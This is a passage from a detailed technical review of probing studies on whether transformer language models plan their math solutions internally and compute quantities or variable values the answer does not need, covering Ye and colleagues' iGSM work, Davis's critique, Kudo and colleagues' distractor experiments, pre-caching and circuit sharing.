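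A random baseline does not address a second problem, that the trained model may compute whether A is necessary only after the probe supplies A's name. The appended name passes through every layer of the frozen model, and its tokens can attend to the whole math problem. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has the full list of necessary quantities by the end of the question. The probe supports only the weaker claim that, given any name on the list, the model can determine in a single pass that the quantity is necessary.

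Davis considers this finding redundant. He accepts that the models write the shortest solutions, and argues that they could not do so reliably without computing the whole solution in advance. But to write the next sentence, a model only has to find one necessary quantity that is ready to be computed. Choosing the first quantity well may take a lot of silent planning, because the model may have to trace a long chain from it to the query, but it does not require a complete list of the necessary quantities.

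### Necessity before the first step

These accuracies measure how well one can read whether a quantity is necessary before the first word of the solution. For re-asked problems, the number of operations is the original problem's.

| Problems | Question last | Question last, re-asked | Question first | Question first, re-asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 15 operations | 99.8% | 93.4% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
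| Medium, 23 operations | 94.7% | 95.9% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Hard, 21 operations | 99.6% | 89.6% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Hard, 32 operations | 95.5% | 92.0% | 99.3% | 97.2% |

The columns for re-asked problems are more informative. In long problems with the original query, most quantities are necessary, so a probe that always predicted "necessary" would do well. Re-asking makes more of them unnecessary. It also tests the probe outside its training data, because Ye and colleagues trained it only on original queries. An accuracy of 90 to 98% under these conditions means that the probe's predictions depend on the query, not only on the chain that the generator built first.

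Accuracy also depends on the position of the question. On re-asked hard problems, it is 96 to 97% when the question comes first and 90 to 92% when it comes last. We would expect a difference in this direction with a causal mask, because when the question comes last, the model can select the necessary quantities only at the question's own tokens and those of the appended name.

The probe for necessity detects something like the mark "wanted" used earlier for propositions, but it does not show whether the model has also computed the quantity's value.

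Small transformers can compute such values without writing them out. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model of the same size to give only the answer. It correctly answered 98.2% of problems with five operations, 58.2% of those with ten and 24.7% of those with 15, where always answering zero would score about 15%. So 12 layers are enough for a handful of operations when the model is trained to answer directly. A model that learns to write out its steps has much less need to compute values internally, and the readings of necessity cannot show whether it does so anyway.

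### How depth limits the planning

Ye and colleagues also tried to read from every layer, not only the last, whether a quantity was necessary. They grouped the necessary quantities by their distance from the query in the dependency graph, from one to eight steps. In a 20-layer model, necessity could be read accurately from early layers for quantities close to the query, but only from later layers for quantities further away. Models of other depths showed the same pattern.

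A search backwards from the query would produce this pattern, with the mark "wanted" spreading from each quantity to its inputs. The pattern does not establish how many steps the model takes per layer. Ye and colleagues say that one layer may perform several, and methods that double their reach with each layer would also find nearby quantities first. Every quantity in this test was necessary, so the curves do not show how often each layer wrongly marks unnecessary quantities.

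The need for depth also shows in the written solutions. A 4-layer model whose hidden states hold 1,920 numbers solved 27.3% of hard problems with 32 operations. A 20-layer model with only 576 numbers per hidden state, and about half as many parameters, solved 87.4%. Both could write out every calculation, so the arithmetic needed little depth. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to planning, since the model has to choose its first quantity before it has written anything. They expect the need for depth would disappear if the training solutions also spelled out the backward reasoning, such as "I want X, X depends on Y, so I need Y first".

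### When the readings and the steps go wrong together

If the model plans with the information the probe picks up, the probe's errors should match errors in the solutions. Ye and colleagues tested this on the unnecessary quantities that models wrote in otherwise correct solutions to re-asked problems. The hard model with the question last wrote 1,566 of them on problems generated with 32 operations. Before the first step, the probe had classified only 370 of these (23.6%) as unnecessary. Its error rate on them was thus 76%, compared with 8% over all quantities in such problems. For the medium model with the question last, the probe was wrong about 51 to 68% of the unnecessary quantities written.

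Many unnecessary steps were thus predictable before the model wrote anything, and Ye and colleagues conclude that planning errors cause them. The match between the probe's errors and these steps is good evidence that the probe reads something related to the model's choices, but weaker evidence that what it reads causes them. Both the model and the probe were trained only on original queries, so both could be biased towards the original chain. Their errors would then coincide even if the model never used the states that the probe reads. Patching could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the states behind a wrong probe prediction and checking whether the unnecessary step disappears, but the study did not try it.

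In wrong solutions, the model usually starts instead to compute a quantity before its inputs are available. The can_next probe, which tests whether a quantity is ready to compute, is right about 99% of the time over all quantities. But on the first wrong quantity in a failed solution, it correctly gave "not ready" in only 57 to 76% of cases when the question came last. When GPT-4 and GPT-4o failed on iGSM problems, they also computed quantities that were unnecessary or not yet ready, although nobody outside OpenAI could probe their states.

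In their first paper, Ye and colleagues take the low accuracy as a sign that the model's internal states were mistaken. In their follow-up a month later, they emphasise the cases in which the probe was right, and describe the model as regretting a step it has just begun. The two accounts are compatible if the timing matters. Ye and colleagues suggest that before writing a name, the model has to compare all the candidates at once and may wrongly treat one as ready. Once the name is written, the model can focus its attention on that quantity's inputs and detect that one is missing. V-probing also adds a name to the text, which is a further reason to doubt that its readings show what the model had worked out beforehand.

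In the follow-up, they applied the readiness probe after each sentence of a solution, to the quantity just computed. If the reading was "not ready", they deleted the sentence and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy more than beam search, a standard method that keeps several candidate continuations and selects the most probable. The model's hidden states had contained usable information that the step was wrong, but without the probe the model would have continued from that step.

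## Knowing dependencies the answer does not need

Ye and colleagues also tested the readiness probe, and the probe for whether one quantity depends on another, on quantities that a correct solution never computes. Both probes were almost always right. Ye and colleagues concluded that their models work out the dependencies throughout a problem, including the parts irrelevant to the question. The probe results are convincing, but it is less clear when the model works out these dependencies, whether they go beyond what training required, and whether the model ever calculates the unnecessary values.

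### Accuracy on unnecessary quantities

In the backpack problem, the number of film studios at Riverview High is an unnecessary quantity. It depends on the number of film studios at Central High only indirectly, in three steps. The Central High number helps determine the school daypacks per film studio, those daypacks count towards the backpacks per film studio, and the backpacks per film studio help determine the Riverview High number. The text doesn't state the middle step. The Riverview High number can be computed once the fifth sentence of the solution gives the backpacks per film studio, but the sixth sentence computes the answer instead.

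Most pairs of quantities are unrelated, so a probe that always answered "no dependency" would be right 83% of the time. High overall accuracy could therefore mean very little, so Ye and colleagues also scored pairs with and without a dependency separately. Always answering "no" would score 0% on the pairs with a dependency.

These are the accuracies for unnecessary quantities in the longest test problems, which need 23 operations (medium) or 32 (hard):

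| Property of the unnecessary quantity | Correct answer | Medium, question last | Medium, question first | Hard, question last | Hard, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on a given other quantity | yes | 99.2% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Depends on a given other quantity | no | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Ready to compute next | yes | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Ready to compute next | no | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

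The figures are between 97.3% and 99.9% at every difficulty level and on re-asked problems. Ye and colleagues compare the trained models with a randomly initialised one only for all quantities together, so the evidence lacks a separate comparison for the unnecessary ones.

The probe detects dependencies almost equally well whether or not they are relevant to the question. In the longest problems, its accuracy on true dependencies is at most 0.3 percentage points lower for unnecessary quantities than for all quantities. This resembles the comparison between B and E in the logic problem, except that here the probe detects dependencies rather than truth.

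The dependency result is weaker evidence when the question comes last, because the probe then uses only the text before the question, and the model cannot yet leave anything out as irrelevant. In the other tests (dependencies with the question first, and readiness in either order), the model has already read the question and could leave out what the answer does not need. Accuracy in these tests is still at least 97.3%, so the model can relate the other quantities to each other even after reading the question.

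### The claim of a level-2 skill

Ye and colleagues call this ability a "level-2" skill. A model could write every training solution without knowing how the unnecessary quantities relate, so they present the result as the first evidence, to their knowledge, that a language model can learn useful skills beyond those it needs to fit its training data.

They also suggest that the result may be an early sign of where the generality in artificial general intelligence could come from. A model that can work out how things in a text are related might, with some further training, use this ability to discover causes or predict the effects of a change. An extended abstract by Ye and colleagues, published at ICLR 2025, repeats these claims but omits the probing results, which are in the full paper.

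Ye and colleagues also claim that this skill sets the models apart from people. Citing a book on the psychology of proof, they say that people work backwards from the question and often overlook whatever they don't need. They did not test any people themselves.

In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues add that knowing all the dependencies explains how the models write the shortest solutions. Once the question names a quantity, a model that knows every dependency could look up everything that quantity depends on. If the models solve the problems this way, the dependencies of unnecessary quantities would go unused in that problem, but knowing the full set would still be part of the method. It would be unnecessary only in the sense that a different method could also have worked.

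### A dependency is not a value

Suppose each film studio in the backpack problem has 14 messenger backpacks instead of 13. The number of film studios at Riverview High then changes from 11 to 3, but every dependency stays the same, as does the point at which each quantity can be computed. A model that used none of the numbers could therefore score perfectly on both probes without being able to calculate anything.

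The value probe's readings give no evidence either way about whether the models derive values the answer does not need, because the correct label for an unnecessary quantity is always "not yet computed". Neither Ye and colleagues nor Davis, in his critique of the study, discusses this limit, but it follows from how the paper defines the probe.

A dependency also follows from the premises. The link between Central High's film studios and Riverview's takes three steps to establish, and the answer does not use it. In this sense, the models can derive conclusions the question does not need, which is all Ye and colleagues claim. But these conclusions concern the structure of the problem. The finding is consistent with the strategy of storing what each node leads to, which can cover the whole dependency graph without establishing any fact off the path to the answer.

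The difference matters even more in logic problems. In the math problems, every quantity has a value because every chain of definitions ends in plain numbers. In the logic problem with the rule "X implies Y", Y depends on X although the premises establish neither. Finding that a model encodes this dependency would not show that Y can be derived, let alone that the model has derived it.

### Beforehand or on demand

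Ye and colleagues write that the model computes which quantities depend on which "before any question is asked". A medium problem with 20 stated quantities has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, and a hard problem with 28 has 756, not counting the unstated totals. Their evidence is that the probe correctly predicts the dependency for whichever pair they choose.

But, as with the readings of necessity, the probe supplies the names of the two quantities. The model might look up the pair among dependencies it has already worked out, or it might start tracing the definitions from one quantity to the other only when the names appear. The probe would be equally accurate in either case. This objection follows from Ye and colleagues' description of the method. Davis does not raise it, and he writes that he did not examine the probing method.

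Their best reply would be that the ability must come from the model's training either way, because the probe has few trainable parameters and is unlikely to learn to follow chains of definitions itself. This is a good argument that the trained model can work out dependencies between unnecessary quantities, but it doesn't show that the model does so unprompted. The contrast with people also depends on timing, since someone who normally ignores irrelevant quantities could still say whether one depends on another if given both names and a moment to check.

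Looking at earlier layers would not easily show whether the model traces dependencies on demand or maps them while reading the problem. If it traced them on demand, we would expect long chains to become readable only in later layers. But we would expect the same if it built a map during reading, because the map would also grow from layer to layer, and the model could use each stage of it at the appended names as soon as that stage existed.

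A more direct test would leave the names out and probe only the hidden states of the problem's own tokens. There are too many possible names to train a separate probe for each, but researchers could choose a few names, generate many problems that contain them, and train an ordinary linear probe for each pair. If a probe could read the dependency, the model must have computed it beforehand, as long as the dependency took several steps and the probe could not just detect that one sentence mentioned both names. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model could store the dependency at a different token or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

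*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies a different task, and its results favour the on-demand account. It tested language models on texts that describe the contents of several boxes and some operations that change them, then end with a question about one box. The main results come from CodeLlama-13B. At the last token before the answer, a probe could read the contents of the box in question, but a probe for the state of all the boxes failed. The paper concludes that the models gather the relevant information when the query arrives, rather than keeping a running record of every box.

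This is a fairer test of what a model does unprompted, because the only box named at the end is the one the task asks about. But the probes read only the last token, so the model could have stored the contents of the other boxes at earlier tokens and copied only what it needed. The result shows that the model selects information for its answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model never worked out the rest.

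### What training already requires

Davis objects to the claim that the skill goes beyond the training data. He points out that Ye and colleagues trained the model to predict the next token, not to solve math problems, and the dependencies between quantities are probably useful for predicting the next token.

He does not explain how they would be useful, but the way Ye and colleagues generate their data suggests an answer. The training text includes the problems as well as the solutions, so the model also learns to predict how a problem continues. No quantity in these problems depends on itself, even indirectly. If the text has already defined Y in terms of X, and the next sentence begins to define X, then Y cannot appear in that definition. A model that represents Y's dependence on X can rule Y out and predict slightly better, whether or not the question turns out to need either quantity.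 Training would therefore favor learning unnecessary dependencies, though the benefit may be small, and the study did not measure it.

Davis also argues that the finding is a weak version of the well-known fact that transformers learn which words are associated. This part of his critique is less persuasive, because associations between words are the same in every text, while the generator draws new dependencies for each problem. Riverview's film studios may depend on backpacks in one problem and on nothing in the next. Only the unstated totals rely on fixed knowledge, such as which items count as backpacks.

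Neither Davis nor Ye and colleagues mention another reason to doubt that the skill exceeds what training requires. A quantity is necessary exactly when the query depends on it, so to write a shortest solution, the model has to find everything the queried quantity depends on. The generator chooses this quantity at random, and the medium models trained on more than 50 million stretches of text, each long enough for at least one problem. Over so many examples, the models learn a general routine for finding what a quantity depends on, given its name.

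The probe itself may trigger the model's routine for finding what a queried quantity depends on. When the question comes last, the text given to the probe stops where the question would begin, and the model next reads the name of a quantity. The model could treat that quantity as the one being asked about, find everything it depends on, and check whether the other named quantity is included. The model's success on re-asked problems shows that it can find the dependencies of quantities the original question did not need.

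A similar process could explain the readiness results. Each sentence of a solution starts by naming a quantity, and the model then has to retrieve the values of that quantity's inputs. The probe adds a name where such a sentence would start. If the model tries to retrieve the inputs of any quantity named there, it will determine whether they are available, even for a quantity that no correct solution would compute.

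Ye and colleagues could reply that this is still generalisation. No training solution deals with the dependencies of two unrelated targets in one problem, yet the models can answer about any pair of quantities, even after reading a different question. Applying a routine to inputs for which training never required it is an achievement, and it could be useful in later tasks, as they suggest. But this is a smaller claim than the original one, because the model would have learned a skill that its training data did require, and the probe would have applied that skill to quantities the model might otherwise have ignored.

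Researchers could test this by training a model on data in which certain names occur only as unnecessary quantities, never in a question or a solution. If the dependencies of these quantities were just as readable, the routine would extend to names for which no solution had ever required it. If they were much harder to read, the original result would depend heavily on every name sometimes being the query.

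### Why training might produce unneeded work

In a transformer, later tokens draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, so an error in predicting a later token also changes the weights that produced those earlier states. Training a model only to predict the next token can therefore still lead it to compute something at one token that is useful only further on. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. They contrast it with breadcrumbs, where the information most useful for the current prediction happens to help with later ones too.

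Myopic training, devised to tell the two apart, stops errors on later tokens from shaping earlier hidden states. A model trained this way cannot learn to prepare for later tokens, so if it does much worse than a normal model, the normal model must have relied on preparation.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which the model reads a sequence of random numbers. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number, x, but with probability p it has to give the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers instead. A two-layer model has difficulty computing ten sines at once. It can much more easily compute one sine at each position in the first layer and add up the stored results in the second.

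The normally trained models did this even when most of the results went unused. With p at 1%, the chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The normally trained model's error was still only 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

Wu and colleagues also probed the hidden states after the first layer and found the sine of each number at that number's own position. The probe was linear, so it could not have computed sin(10x) from x itself. They appended nothing to the text, and the causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting what the probe reads. The math problems lack this kind of evidence that the model computes a value beforehand and usually never uses it. However, the sine is a single calculation on a single number, and the text up to that point does not show whether it will be needed.

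Preparation of this kind mattered less in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues found little of it in GPT-2, where breadcrumbs explained most of the results, but a noticeable amount in the larger Pythia 2.8B.

Later studies also found that planning ahead depends on the task and the size of the model. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mainly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a network prepared much further ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looked for internal features that represent a word the model is going to write and influence the words leading up to it. Such planning was more common in larger Qwen-3 language models, but planning several tokens ahead was still rare at 14 billion parameters.

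*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds an explanation that involves no preparation, which it calls circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so if it learns to compute something because it is useful at one position, it may also compute it at positions where it is not useful.

One study tested this idea on a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Linear probes could still read the state of these squares better than chance, but less accurately than the state of squares that did matter. This gap grew in deeper layers.

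To find out why the model represented these squares, Rofin and colleagues repeated its training, split each change to the weights into three parts by source, and measured how much each part contributed to the final representation. For squares with no effect on the next move, the need to predict that move made no detectable contribution (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74, in the paper's units). Preparation for later moves contributed a little (0.55 to 3.05), and circuit sharing apparently contributed more (2.93 to 9.91).

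Each of these mechanisms could explain part of what Ye and colleagues found. When the question comes last, any quantity in the problem could be the query, so working out all the dependencies in advance could be useful, just as it is useful to compute sines that will probably go unused. When the question comes first, this is less useful. The model may still have to track quantities whose relevance is unclear until it reads later sentences, but by the end of the problem it can determine which ones are unnecessary. Relating those quantities to each other would then not help it prepare the answer, yet their dependencies are almost as readable as when the question comes last.

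Circuit sharing could explain this, because the weights that find what the query depends on also process the names of all other quantities. This explanation is compatible with both accounts of the timing, since the weights could find the dependencies when those names occur in the problem, which would produce a map beforehand, or only when the probe appends the names.

The Othello result weakly supports the second possibility. The Othello probes read the model's states without adding anything to the input, and squares that mattered were easier to read than squares that did not. In the math problems, necessary and unnecessary quantities are almost equally readable, as we would expect if the probe turned each quantity into a query by naming it. However, the tasks are very different, and a square that has no effect on the next move may still matter later in the game.

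## The value of a variable the answer does not need

Ye and colleagues' value probe counted every unnecessary value as "not yet computed", so it could not show whether their models calculated such values. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict the actual value of an unneeded variable, using ordinary language models and very short problems. In the April 2025 version of the paper, the probes predicted this value almost perfectly before the model began to write, but in the 2026 version they predicted it correctly less than half the time.

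### One unused equation

The problems are lists of equations that end in a question. One of them reads:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?

These letters are variables, unrelated to the propositions in the logic problem. The answer takes two steps, B = 5 and then A = 6. The equations also give C = 9, but nothing uses C, so its value is an off-path fact. Kudo and colleagues call C a distractor. B and C each combine two given digits, so they are equally hard to work out, and any difference between them should reflect something other than difficulty.

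The letters, digits and plus or minus signs vary from problem to problem, and every value is a single digit. The layout never changes. The question is always about the first variable, which depends on the second, and the third is never needed. Three solved examples in the same layout precede each problem. The causal mask prevents the model from using the question when it processes the tokens of "C = 4 + 5", but the examples give it a basis for guessing that the question will not need C.

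They also show the model what to write. For the problem above, the chain of thought copies the equations for A and B, states that B = 5, repeats the equation for A, substitutes 5 for B, and ends with A = 6. C never appears in it. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B, reproduced the whole chain correctly on every test problem.

Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every token, every layer and each of the three variables. Each probe predicts one of the ten digits from a single hidden state. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. Because the layout is fixed, a probe can target the third variable, for example, without the variable's name being appended to the text. This avoids the main weakness of V-probing, which is that the appended name might prompt the model to compute the information being probed.

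For each variable, they report the best accuracy that any probe reached before the chain of thought. They also report the earliest token at which some layer's probe was more than 90% accurate, and treat that token as the point where the model has worked out the value.

### A new split and the opposite result

The figures below are the best accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B before it starts writing. "Mixed" examples are 50 randomly generated problems, which do not reveal that the third variable is unnecessary for the answer.

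| Version | Solved examples in the prompt | A (asked for) | B (needed) | C (not needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | same layout | 46.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| April 2025 | mixed | 45.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 2026 | same layout | 17.2% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| 2026 | mixed | 18.1% | 49.4% | 43.3% |

In the April 2025 version, B and C both passed the 90% threshold within their own equations, the earliest point at which the text determines them. Kudo and colleagues inferred that the model solves equations whether or not the answer needs them, and called this "somewhat redundant internal reasoning".

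Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) published the 2026 version under the same title at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. To stop the probes from memorising answers, they split the problems differently, so that a calculation such as 4 + 5 never appeared in both the probes' training problems and their test problems. The readings of B and C fell by more than half, and no probe for C passed the threshold at any token, even with the threshold lowered to 85%. Kudo and colleagues now suggest that the model may have an efficient mechanism that avoids deriving variables the answer does not need.

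The new split probably caused the drop, because little else changed that could explain it. Both versions train the probes on 10,000 problems, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The probe formula in the 2026 version includes a constant for each digit, which the formula in the earlier appendix lacks, but an extra constant makes a probe more flexible and should not halve its accuracy. Kudo and colleagues also redid their patching experiments and left out two small models they trained from scratch, but neither change affects the probe readings for Qwen2.5-7B.

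The probes in the 2026 version still work where we would expect them to. In a simpler problem that states "B = 2", they read B before the chain of thought with 100% accuracy. They also read the calculated B with 100% accuracy during the chain, from about the point where the model is ready to write it, even though that sum was not in their training data. So the new split lowers the probes' accuracy at tokens where it is doubtful that the model has calculated anything, but it does not make calculated values unreadable in general.

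### How a probe can do the sum itself

A probe that correctly predicts that C is 9 may be decoding the 9 from the hidden state, or it may be computing it from a 4 and a 5 encoded there. Attention can easily bring both digits into one hidden state, since they are only a few tokens apart. A linear probe can then compute their sum in at least two ways.

The probe can memorise the result for each pair of digits. Only 55 sums and 55 differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so there are 110 possible expressions, 11 for each result. If all are equally common, each occurs as the definition of C about 90 times among 10,000 training problems. If each expression also leaves its own recognisable pattern in the hidden state, which consists of several thousand numbers, the probe can learn that the patterns for 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 both go with 9, and likewise for the other expressions. It could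 learn arbitrary answers just as well. Such a probe scores close to 100% if the test problems repeat the same expressions, but it has no memorised answer to use for new ones. The new split detects this kind of memorisation.

A probe can also add. This is less obvious, because a linear probe only computes weighted sums and compares them, but here that is enough. Suppose that the hidden state contains the two digits separately, as numbers u and v. The probe gives each possible result k, from 0 to 9, the score

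2k(u + v) − k²

and picks the k with the highest score. For any given k, this is a weighted sum of u and v plus a constant: both weights are 2k, and the constant is −k². It equals (u + v)² − (u + v − k)². The first part is the same for every k, and the second part is smallest when k = u + v, so the correct sum always wins.

For 2 + 3 and 4 + 5, the scores are:

| Expression | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 | k = 9 |
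|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 21 | 24 | **25** | 24 | 21 | 16 | 9 |
| 4 + 5 | 45 | 56 | 65 | 72 | 77 | 80 | **81** |

The probe predicts both sums correctly, although the hidden state does not contain 5 as the result of the first sum or 9 as the result of the second. Because it adds the digits instead of memorizing an answer for each pair, it would be right about 4 + 5 even if it had seen 4 and 5 only in other sums. The new split removes the pair from the training data but not the digits, so it cannot show whether the probe is doing the addition itself.

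The minus signs limit this trick. For u − v, the weight on v would have to be −2k instead of 2k, and a linear probe has only one fixed weight for each number in the hidden state. Adding a third number that represents the sign does not solve the problem, as four expressions are enough to show:

- 3 + 2 = 5 and 5 − 0 = 5
- 3 + 0 = 3 and 5 − 2 = 3

If the hidden state represents the two digits and the sign separately, the probe's score for 5 minus its score for 3 is a constant plus one contribution from each digit and one from the sign. Both lines use 3 and 5 once each as the first digit, 0 and 2 once each as the second, and each sign once, so the differences must add up to the same total on both lines. But the total has to be positive on the first line, where the answer is 5, and negative on the second, where it is 3. No linear probe can therefore get all four right from separate representations.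 It could if the model had already attached the sign to the second digit, storing −2 instead of 2, which requires some computation but not the calculation itself.

Because of this limit, adding is a poor explanation for the 99% readings of April 2025. Memorised results explain them better, and also explain why the readings fell when the test used new expressions.

In the 2026 version, the accuracies are much lower, and the limit does not rule out a probe that adds the two digits itself. A probe that treated every minus as a plus would get all 55 sums right, as well as the ten differences in which the second digit is 0. That is 65 of the 110 expressions, or 59%, which is higher than the 43.7% for C or the 47.7% for B. A trained probe might not find this rule, and the test set contains only some of the expressions, so its accuracy could differ from 59%. But a probe could reach the accuracies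 that Kudo and colleagues report even if the model had calculated nothing. Running the same probes on a randomly initialised model, as Ye and colleagues did, would help to show how much of this accuracy comes from the probe.

### Whether the model skips the distractor

In the 2026 version, the probes cannot reliably read B or C before the chain of thought. They score 4 percentage points higher on B than on C, but both scores are more than 40 points below the threshold. This suggests that Qwen2.5-7B either has mostly not worked out the two values before it starts to write or holds them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. If it has not calculated B, the lower score for C is not evidence that it calculates B and skips C.

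The prompts with mixed examples support this. When every example has the same layout, the model can learn that the third variable, C, is not needed and ignore it. With 50 random examples, it cannot rule C out before the question, which comes last. If the model had been skipping C because the examples showed that C was irrelevant, C should have been easier to read with random examples, but the result barely changed, from 43.7% to 43.3%.

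Kudo and colleagues base their suggestion on the contrast between C and the variables that the answer requires. During the chain of thought, the probes recover B with 100% accuracy and C with at most 23.7%. But the model follows the examples in writing B's value into the chain and never writing C's, and to write "B = 5" it must have the 5 available at that point. The probe results show that the model does not also work out C at the tokens of the chain, which is some evidence for goal-directed derivation there. They do not show what the model does with C while it reads the problem, which is when a model that derives everything in advance would derive C.

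The table covers eight other models, to examine the small gap before the chain of thought more closely. The last column is for a needed variable in the same place as C, from a problem with only two equations, "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3". All figures are the best accuracies before the chain of thought in the 2026 version.

| Model | B (needed) | C (not needed) | Needed variable in the last equation |
|---|---|---|---|
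| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 43.7% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.3% | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.8% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.6% | 47.8% | 56.1% |
| Yi1.5-9B | 43.5% | 36.7% | 36.9% |
| Yi1.5-34B | 40.8% | 27.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 27.2% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 29.1% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 29.9% | 22.0% | 28.9% |

C is harder to read than B in every model except Qwen2.5-32B. It is also harder to read than the needed variable in the last column in all nine models, though only by 0.2 points in Yi1.5-9B. This pattern is too consistent to dismiss as noise. In the two Llama models, C may not be readable at all. The probe scores 18% on C in both, about the same as it scores in most of the nine models on A, which takes two steps. A probe can probably score that much by favouring the most common digits.

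The gap may arise because B is relevant to the question and C is not, but it may also come from the layout. By the time the model reads "B = 2 + 3", B has already appeared in "A = 1 + B". C is new when its equation begins, and no earlier equation depends on it. A model might attend more to a variable that has already appeared, even before it reads the question. This would also explain why the mixed examples made no difference, since they keep the earlier mention of B. A problem with two equations that the question does not need, such as "D = 1 + C, C = 4 + 5", would separate the two explanations, because C would have an earlier mention and still be irrelevant. If C became as readable as B, the earlier mention would be the cause.

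The 90% threshold hides most of these differences. It classes both Llama3.1-8B, at 18.5%, and Qwen2.5-32B, at 64.4%, as not having worked out C. Qwen2.5-32B's score could mean that it calculates C in many problems, only narrows the value down, or holds the two digits in a form that the probe can add more easily. Other researchers have since re-tested this task.

### What the early readings are used for

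Even where a probe can partly read B before the chain, the model seems to make little use of it. Kudo and colleagues tested this on the two-equation problem by patching, copying some of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another, one equation and four layers at a time. They fixed the text of the chain up to the token of interest, so that the patch could act only through the hidden states. Replacing the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem statement had almost no effect on the value the model then wrote for B, but replacing them where the model had just copied that equation into the chain did change the value. In the Llama, Yi and Mistral models, the problem statement had a weak influence.

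This fits the view that the model calculates B when it needs to write it, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model had also calculated B earlier. The chain repeats "B = 2 + 3" immediately before the result, so the model can add those digits without using an earlier value of B, even if one is available. The test would be even less informative for C, because no part of a correct solution depends on C.

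B may be so hard to read before the output because the model writes out every step. Kudo and colleagues also tested the two-equation problem with solved examples that gave only the final answer. The best accuracy in reading B before the output rose from 50.5% to 69.1%, and the model answered 77.8% of the problems correctly. With examples that gave only "B = 5, A = 6", the accuracy in reading B was 69.7%. The model therefore appears to do more of the work in advance, or at least to gather the digits sooner, when it will have less room to write out the steps.

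Kudo and colleagues did not add a distractor to these shorter formats, where it would be more informative than in the original experiment. A model that must answer immediately has to get from the digits to A without writing B down, so its hidden states are more likely to contain B. If B became readable while C stayed unreadable, that would be evidence that the model skips C. With the full chain, both readings are too low for this comparison.

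### Two small models with different training

The April 2025 version also contains an experiment that the 2026 version leaves out. Kudo and colleagues trained two eight-layer transformers from scratch on equations alone. They trained the expert model on 200,000 problems, all in the layout with a third variable that the answer does not need. They trained the general model on a million problems made of random combinations of up to three equations. After training, both models solved nearly every problem in the layout with the unneeded variable.

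| | Best reading of A | Best reading of B | Best reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert model | 100% | 83.2% | 21.5% |
| General model | 100% | 98.8% | 98.2% |

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the general model calculates every equation, needed or not, while the expert model skips the distractor. They suggest that the reading of B is lower in the expert model because a fixed layout lets the model get A without calculating B = 5. It can add the first three digits in order, 1 + 2 + 3, which resembles rule synthesis in logic.

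The contrast shows that the method can give different results for different models. If the probe could always do the arithmetic itself, it would have recovered C from both. But it can do the arithmetic only if one hidden state contains both digits. The expert model's training doesn't reward bringing the 4 and the 5 together, because its answers never depend on either. The general model's training does, because the question could have been about C. The probe's results could therefore differ because the models gather different digits, rather than because they calculate different sums.

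In the general model, the probe's accuracy on C first passed 90% at the second-to-last token of the question, "A = ?", rather than within C's own equation. By then the model had probably read the letter A and could have dropped C, yet information about C was still present or had only just appeared. It is uncertain whether that information was the sum, 9, or only the numbers being added, 4 and 5, because this experiment appeared in the version without the stricter split. Repeating it with that split would remove the memorised results, but the probe might still be doing the addition itself. Training would still most likely explain why the general model, which had sometimes needed the third variable, kept track of it while the other model, which had never needed it, did not.

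## Copied, computed or used

When a probe reads a 9 after "C = 4 + 5", the hidden state may contain the sum, or it may contain only the two digits, which the probe can add itself. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, devised tests that distinguish these cases and also check whether the model uses the value. So far the tests cover only values the answer needs.

### A digit that is present but hard to read

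Shalev Merin began with a digit copied from the question, a simpler case than a sum. Minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token, can show whether a trace of this digit reaches the last token of the prompt.

Suppose a math question mentions 137 eggs. We write ten versions, with 130 to 139 eggs, and run the model on each. We average the ten hidden states at the last token and subtract this average from each. This removes everything the versions share, so any remaining difference must come from the changed digit. We then train a linear probe on such differences and test whether it can identify the digit in questions it has not seen.

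The study used 77 questions from GSM8K and four models: two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Ouro, a language model that runs the same layers up to four times. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Minimal pairs | Ordinary probe | Best ordinary probe with more training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 92–97% | 15–23% | 36% (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 79% on average | 14–17% | 31% (45,249 questions) |
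| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88% on average | 12–14% | 19% (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% on average | 13–27% | 52% (45,249 questions) |

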